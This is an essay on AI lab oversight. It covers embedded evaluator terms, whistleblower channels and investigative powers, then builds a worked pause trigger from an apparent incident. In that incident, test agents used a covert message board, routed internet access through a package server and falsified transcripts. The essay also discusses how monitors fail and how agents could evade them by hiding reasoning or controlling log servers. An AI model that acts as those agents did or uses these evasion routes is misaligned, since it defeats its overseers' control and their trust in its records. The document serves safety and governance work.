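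OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published detailed conditions, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
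| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
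| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | Whether they affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |
| Further limit on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for checking triggers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and under Transluce's terms the public would hear nothing about such a model. OpenAI's board committee on safety would, because it receives the full report. Apollo's rule on conversations would constrain Apollo if it asked why the on-call staff let a test continue. Logs record when an alert arrived, but often only the people involved can explain what they made of it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes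 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may at least tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

He welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It describes the pilot as a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

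Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a missed deadline, which nobody can fix afterwards.

The bank comparison makes both arrangements look stronger than they are. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it examines, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses the ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. A financial auditor with similar ties would have to decline the work. METR's staffing may improve, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but the money does not change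 Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before there is much to audit, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is right about most safety claims, but an evaluator can use logs to check whether a company obeyed a well-written trigger, even without a mature science of misalignment.

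### Checks from within

Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were sound, but this kind of review suits triggers, which consist largely of procedure. An annual review could catch a lapse like Anthropic's overdue round of tests, but usually too late to affect the decision, so it works mainly as a deterrent.

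Staff see problems sooner, and Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. SB 53 now requires every large developer to give employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and pass reports to its directors each quarter. The law also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It does not give the same protection to engineers in other roles who happen to notice something odd.

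These channels work better when the rule is precise. An employee needs only the timestamps to show that a four-hour limit ran out, and doesn't have to argue with more senior people about whether the company was careless.

### Stronger powers

Some critics of the August investigation want independent investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board can subpoena records, so it doesn't need an airline's invitation, and the airline can't set the scope of the inquiry. The board looks for causes and leaves punishment to others, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could let an AI developer speak more freely when it fears lawsuits, as OpenAI had reason to after the breach.

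Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period resembles a trigger with a default action, because work stays on hold until the time has passed. Lawmakers would still have to define "much stronger". The power to block training would add a decision owner who does not work for the developer, which every framework now lacks.

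Cost is a fair objection, but probably the weakest. The August investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI, at list prices, to help analyse roughly one week of events, and OpenAI paid for it. A full inquiry into training could take weeks or months, but a company that paused some of its training for two weeks after the same incident can afford one. Smaller developers would find the cost harder to bear, and a law could reserve full inquiries for the most serious cases.

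Secrecy is harder to dismiss, because every outsider with deep access gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on its own premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it then controls the evaluators' tools as well as their access.

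Regulatory capture can mean two things here. An inspector may grow too close to the company, as Gyges says METR has and as IndyMac's regulator did. Large companies may also shape the law in their own favor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's November plan this way, according to Axios. The second concern has some basis. A leaked earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. A federal law that replaced SB 53 could remove a duty to follow published frameworks before a stronger one was shown to work. Congress could avoid that by leaving the state duties in place.

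A power only to require a written answer would meet less resistance. When the air accident board makes a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary doesn't have to follow it but must answer in writing within 90 days. Under a similar rule for AI developers, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly, by a fixed date, why it disagreed with METR about the July models or what it would do if METR was right.

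## A worked example of turning a review finding into a trigger

Outside evaluators can check whether a company obeyed a trigger only if someone has written one. One finding in OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident warrants a trigger. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who let the tests resume in July did not know the board existed.

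An imaginary developer in the same position could turn this finding into a trigger in six steps. All of this developer's numbers are invented.

### Step 1: List what people could see at the time

The reviewers begin with the records that existed before anyone knew the outcome. For each entry they note the time and who had read it, because a log line that nobody read could not have prompted anyone to act. For the real incident, OpenAI's technical report supports a list like this:

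| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first note on the message board | Nobody |
| 26 May, 18:24 | An agent gets the internal package server, which supplies software to agents, to contact an outside address | Possibly the team in the next row |
| Around 26 May, no time given | A team sees the message board and the forbidden internet access | That team |
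| 27 June, no time given | A security tool flags a scan of the internal network | The on-call responders |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after the package server fails | The leaders in charge of the response |

OpenAI's table of key events lists many of the agents' actions to the minute but omits the team's observation in May and the alert of 27 June. A trigger depends most on entries like those two, because its time limit starts when a person or tool detects something.

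*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records investigators need, including timestamped logs of everything the agent received and produced, its written reasoning, a history of recent changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Developers should keep complete logs for a set period that is longer than the delay in noticing a problem, and extend it when an incident needs more study. The paper gives 30 days as Anthropic's default for storing inputs and outputs. A developer that kept its internal logs for only 30 days would have lost those of 26 May by 25 June, two days before the first security alert.

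Their list covers agents and tools, but a trigger also needs records of which people received an alert, when they opened it, whom they told and what they decided.

Agents can damage the evidence too. In its report on the August investigation with Redwood Research, METR estimates that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also notes that the new package server installed on 6 July started without the old message board. OpenAI had, however, preserved the old server's storage. The imaginary developer should likewise copy the evidence before repairing anything, and take its signals from systems that agents cannot alter.

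### Step 2: Propose several signals

The broken restriction is a better signal than the message board because it doesn't depend on the method the agent used. A filter that searched the package server for files in which agents leave each other notes would have caught the activity in May but missed it in July, because after the rebuild the agents put their messages in folder names.

| Signal | Where the developer measures it | What else it could catch |
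|---|---|---|
| A run that should be offline contacts an outside address | The network gateway and every shared server | Escapes by other routes, and badly configured networks |
| A run uses a password or key that nobody issued to it | Login records | Stolen credentials, including theft by a human intruder |
| A run touches a decoy, such as a fake key that no task requires | The decoy | Snooping for any purpose |
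| An employee reports that a run has broken a restriction | A form that records the time | Failures that nobody thought to build a detector for |

The second column matters as much as the first. In the real incident, the agents' machines had no direct internet connection, but the agents reached the internet by making the package server send requests for them. A check on the machines alone would have found only traffic to a server they were allowed to use.

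The employee's report is the signal closest to the original finding, because people noticed the problem in May before any tool did. OpenAI's plan also covers staff reports. It includes decoys as well, which should cause few false alarms because legitimate work doesn't require touching them.

Each extra signal adds false alarms. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors, each set to a 10% false alarm rate, together sent 47% of cases to review. The developer should therefore set one limit on the false alarm rate for all its signals combined.

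### Step 3: Test the signals on ordinary months

A signal that appeared before the incident may appear just as often when nothing is wrong. To find out, the developer takes logs from the incident and from eleven ordinary months, divides them into weeks, and removes dates and project names. Reviewers who don't know which weeks belong to the incident then mark what they would have stopped. These reviewers should be new staff or outside evaluators, because employees who lived through the incident would recognise it.

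The reviewers will need AI to help them read so much material, and they will have to check its work. In the August investigation, METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. The reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the cases that an AI system has cleared.

The developer must also test its thresholds on different data from the data used to set them. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a detector for agents that leak information, reports that a threshold set on the detector's own training cases did not carry over to new ones. *Agentic Commerce Bench* uses a stricter method. It sets thresholds using only honest cases, keeping false alarms within a stated limit, and only then counts how many attacks are caught. A developer that copied this method could not keep adjusting the threshold until it just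 caught the known incident.

A developer can use data from ordinary months to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms. Estimating how often it catches real breaches takes more than one incident, so the developer needs staged breaches, preferably carried out by people who have not read the review. If the detector catches 54 of 60 staged breaches, the best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

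A detector can look far better on a test set than it will in use. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones. More than 99% of its alerts will be right if half the runs in the test are dangerous, but fewer than 2% will be right in use if only one run in 10,000 is dangerous. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does, so their headline scores are a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use.

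An average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one kind of work. Suppose the developer has 9,000 coding runs a month, of which 0.1% cause false alarms, and 1,000 hacking tests, of which 4.1% do. The overall rate is only 0.5%, but 41 of the 50 false alarms come from the hacking tests. Staff would learn to dismiss alerts from the kind of work that led to the Hugging Face breach. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to limit false alarms separately for each kind of work.

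### Step 4: Set the threshold

Let *C* be the cost of pausing, *L* the loss that a pause would avert, and *p* the probability that something is seriously wrong. Under the negligence rule from the flood experiment, a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected loss, which here is *p* × *L*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the probability above which the developer should pause:

> pause if *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

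In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the same formula to Aesop's fable. When the boy shouts, six villagers run to help, and each loses an hour's work worth $10. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above $60 ÷ $600, or 10%. He might be wrong nine times out of ten and still be following the best policy. *The threshold model revisited* describes an equivalent formula that doctors use to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

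For the imaginary developer, pausing an experiment costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 200, so it should pause when the chance of serious trouble is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. It has 10,000 runs a month, one of them dangerous. Its signals together catch 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flag 0.5% of ordinary ones. (The two figures of 0.5% are unrelated.) In an average month it can expect these results:

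| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary runs | 50 | 9,949 | 9,999 |

The chance that an alert is real is 0.9 ÷ 50.9, or 1.8%. That is more than three times the threshold, so the developer should pause after every alert, even though nearly all of them are false. Pausing loses 51 units a month and prevents an expected loss of 180.

The calculation assumes that people will keep responding to alerts that are almost always false. Roulston and Smith examine what happens if they don't. In their simplest model, the villagers' willingness to respond rises in step with the probability at which the boy shouts. If the burden of responding is small compared with the loss, he does best to wait until he is about 58% sure there is a wolf. They note that Britain's severe weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings. Their model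 assumes, rather than measures, how false alarms affect obedience, so the 58% should not be copied. It is believable, though, that false alarms make people less willing to respond, and this would hurt the developer. If tired responders act on only a third of alerts, chosen more or less at random, the net benefit falls from 129 units a month to 43.

The developer can raise the threshold and miss more real cases, or it can check each alert before pausing the whole experiment. Medicine again has a model for the second option. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds. Below the lower one a doctor does nothing, above the upper one the doctor treats at once, and in between the doctor orders a test.

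Suppose that software freezes only the run that raised the alert, and a responder then has 30 minutes to show that nothing is wrong. The freeze and the check together cost 0.05 units. The responder clears 90% of the false alarms in time and wrongly clears 5% of the real ones.

| Per month | Pause after every alert | Freeze one run and check first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments paused | 51 | 6 |
| Chance that a pause is justified | 1.8% | 15% |
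| Cost of checks and pauses | 51 | 8 |
| Expected loss averted | 180 | 171 |
| Net benefit | 129 | 163 |

The check lets slightly more danger through, but its benefits far outweigh this as long as less than about a fifth of the avertable loss occurs during the 30 minutes. Freezing the suspect run helps keep that share low. The check must also use different evidence from the first alert. If both rely on the agent's written reasoning, an agent that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

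The developer may have to start from the number of alerts its staff can handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that review capacity usually determines the acceptable false alarm rate. If responders can check 60 alerts a month, the developer looks for the settings that catch the most staged breaches without exceeding 60, then confirms that the chance of danger after an uncleared alert is still above *C* ÷ *L*. Alerting on a single outside request might flag 300 ordinary runs a month, because software often looks for updates, while requiring three requests within an hour might keep the total from all signals at 50.

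The developer also has to decide what to count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions, and one run can contain thousands of actions. Even a very low rate can be unworkable at a large company. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them raised moderate alerts, many during deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. At the imaginary developer's rate of 0.5%, even 20 million sessions would have produced 100,000 alerts.

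A 90% detection rate may be optimistic as well. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, a threshold strict enough to use for halting an agent caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the time of the first leak. If the imaginary developer's signals caught 26% of dangerous runs and still flagged 0.5% of ordinary ones, a flagged run would have a 0.52% chance of being dangerous, which is barely enough to justify a pause without a further check.

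### Step 5: Assign the decision

The duty security officer is a better decision owner than the researcher who launched the experiment, because the researcher will want to see it finished. A second officer acts as deputy and gets the call if the first has not answered within ten minutes. If neither has cleared the alert after 30 minutes, software pauses the experiment. This requires tools that the developer may not have yet. OpenAI, for example, was still building company-wide controls for halting tests when it published its report.

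The rule should specify that an officer can clear an alert only by showing that the run's written plan allowed the event or that the measurement was wrong. Both are questions of fact that someone can settle within half an hour by reading the plan and the logs. If "probably harmless" were enough, an officer could dismiss almost anything that happened during a hacking test, where hostile-looking behaviour is normal.

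The company will sometimes have a good reason to continue despite an uncleared alert. An override should require two signatures, one from outside the research department, and it should expire, as a bank regulator's waiver does. Restarting needs its own rule, because the real developer restarted its tests without combining what different employees already knew.

### Step 6: Rehearse it, log it and protect it

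The developer runs an unannounced drill every quarter, including one on a weekend and one in which the duty officer deliberately does not answer. It also sends a harmless test signal through the system every day. Without this signal, a month with no alerts could mean either that the agents behaved well or that a detector broke on the second day.

For every alert, the log records when the event happened, when the officer was called, what the officer decided and why, and what investigators later found. After six months, the developer will have about 300 alerts and can compare its real false alarm rate with the one it assumed. Two false alarms in one week are a poor reason to change the rule, because the developer expected 50 a month. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, suggest judging weather forecasts in a similar way, by whether they led to good decisions over a whole season.

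The finished trigger reads:

> 1. This rule covers every training and test run. An alert begins if a run whose plan forbids internet access makes three requests to outside addresses within an hour, measured at the gateway and all shared servers; if a run uses a key that nobody issued to it, or accesses a decoy; if an employee reports that a run has broken a restriction; or if the logs needed for these checks stop for 10 minutes.
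> 2. Software immediately freezes the runs involved, copies their logs and calls the duty security officer. If the officer does not answer within 10 minutes, it calls the deputy.
> 3. Within 30 minutes of the alert, the officer must either pause the experiment and all runs that share an affected server, or clear the alert by recording evidence that the run's plan allowed the event or that the measurement was wrong.
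> 4. If the officer does neither in that time, software carries out the pause.
> 5. The head of security and a member of the safety committee from outside research may together override a pause if they give a written reason. The override expires after 24 hours.
> 6. Only the head of safety may approve a restart, after reading and signing every alert and employee report from the past 60 days that concerns the same systems.
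> 7. Only the safety committee may change this rule, in writing. Stricter changes apply at once. Looser ones need 60 days' notice to all staff and never apply to an experiment that has already begun or to an open alert.

An outsider with the records could check nearly all of this. The gateway logs, login records and report forms show whether the condition occurred, and the call records and pause times show whether the officer met the deadline. The weakest point is the evidence for clearing an alert, because a signature doesn't prove that the stated reason was sound. Each quarter, an outside evaluator could reopen a random tenth of the cleared alerts, about 14 cases, to check whether the evidence justified clearing them.

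Had this rule been in place during the real incident, a report from the team in May would have frozen the agents concerned and started the clock. The officer could not have cleared the alert, because the plan did not allow the access. A responder's report of the message board on 27 June would have had the same effect. Because the rule was written from this incident, catching it is only weak evidence that the rule would catch others.

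### Fitting the last incident

OpenAI cautions that future incidents may not resemble this one. The trigger therefore relies on broken restrictions, decoys and employee reports instead of the specific tricks these agents used. The developer can test the approach by drafting a trigger from some of its past incidents and trying it on others that the drafters have not seen.

In one such trial, on OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026, the trigger does only moderately well. In one case, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites although their instructions allowed only local files. If those agents had permission to use the internet for other purposes, the gateway signal would not apply, and the trigger would depend on an employee noticing. The developer could add a signal for uploads but would then have to repeat the tests in step 3, because the new signal's false alarms would count toward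 the limit. The employee's report belongs in the rule, even though it is the hardest signal to measure, because no list of signals will be complete.

### Gaming the trigger

Researchers who dislike interruptions could write plans that allow internet access for every run. The gateway signal would then never fire, and the records would show perfect compliance. To guard against this, the developer can publish the share of runs with internet access each month and have the security team approve the permission. Officers could also clear alerts too readily, which the outside evaluator's sample should reveal. Managers could discourage employees from filing reports, which is harder to detect, but a team that never files any is worth visiting.

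Agents may also try to avoid detection. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, a reader asked how the company tests its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that monitors should for now be able to see this in its written reasoning. That answer is weaker if models reveal less in their reasoning, as OpenAI later found with Astra. Signals from the gateway and login records do not depend on what an agent writes, but they are vulnerable if an agent takes control of the servers that store them, as agents did with the package server in June. The developer should therefore store the logs on a separate system.

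Another reader worried that publishing details of the monitoring could help models evade it. The researcher thought it was more important to encourage other companies to monitor too. The developer can reduce the conflict by publishing the rule but keeping the location of its decoys secret.

### Guessed probabilities

It is a guess that one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and another that a breach would be 200 times as bad as a pause, so it matters how wrong these guesses can be before the decision changes. This table varies only the share of dangerous runs and keeps the detector and the check the same.

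| Dangerous runs | Chance of danger after an alert | Chance of danger if the check does not clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.17% |

With a threshold of 0.5%, the developer should pause after an uncleared alert in the first three rows. Its guess could be ten times too high or too low without changing the rule. In the last row, pausing would no longer be justified.

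Dangerous runs also come in clusters, which the table does not account for. METR estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests joined the message board, so several in every hundred may have misbehaved during one experiment, while other months may have had none. After one real alert, neighbouring runs are therefore much more likely to be dangerous, which is a good reason to pause the whole experiment.

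The loss is harder to estimate than the probability. People who cannot estimate the loss from a breach may still be able to say how many needless pauses they would accept to prevent one. An answer of 199 implies a threshold probability of 1 in 200. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* builds on a similar comparison, in which doctors weigh the harm of treating a healthy patient against that of leaving a sick one untreated. Doctors will treat suspected malaria on fairly weak evidence, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Different departments will probably give different answers, and it is better to discover this at a meeting than during an alert.

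For the most severe risks, the guesses may vary so widely that the formula supports both pausing and continuing. A company that thinks the chance of catastrophe is between one in a thousand and one in a billion learns little by multiplying it by an enormous loss. The trigger should then require a modest step that makes sense across most of that range, such as a week's delay and an outside review.

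### When judgement should replace the rule

Someone who decides on the day has to make the same guesses, with less time and more at stake personally. A pause is certain to delay colleagues who are waiting for results, while the harm from not pausing is uncertain and may fall on strangers. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* presents a mathematical model of how doctors decide. In it, a doctor whose intuition gives enough weight to the harms of treatment will demand more certainty before treating than the expected benefits and harms justify. The model has not been tried on engineers, but an engineer who can picture an angry research director more easily than a breach at another company could likewise demand too much certainty before pausing.

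A written rule also protects junior staff, who can pause an experiment without having to win an argument with the person who launched it. And it leaves a record the company can learn from, because 50 applications of one rule are much easier to score than 50 judgements each made for its own reasons.

An officer who sees something alarming that fits none of the signals should still be able to pause the experiment at once, and no one should use the rule as an excuse for waiting. Only decisions that reduce caution need the two signatures, because pressure does the most damage there.

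Those signatures are sometimes justified. A pause can itself be dangerous, for instance if the affected server also supports the tools responders are using to contain an intrusion. A faulty update may also set off 400 alerts in an hour, and freezing every run would protect nobody. The officers should handle the emergency as they think best and record their reasons, and the safety committee should decide afterwards whether the rule needs another exception.

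Some decisions should not have an automatic trigger. If a danger has no past cases, no realistic test and no estimate agreed to within a factor of a thousand, a precise threshold would be a guess that looks more certain than it is. The developer can still write down who must decide, by what date and on what evidence, and keep the model out of use until that person has signed off.
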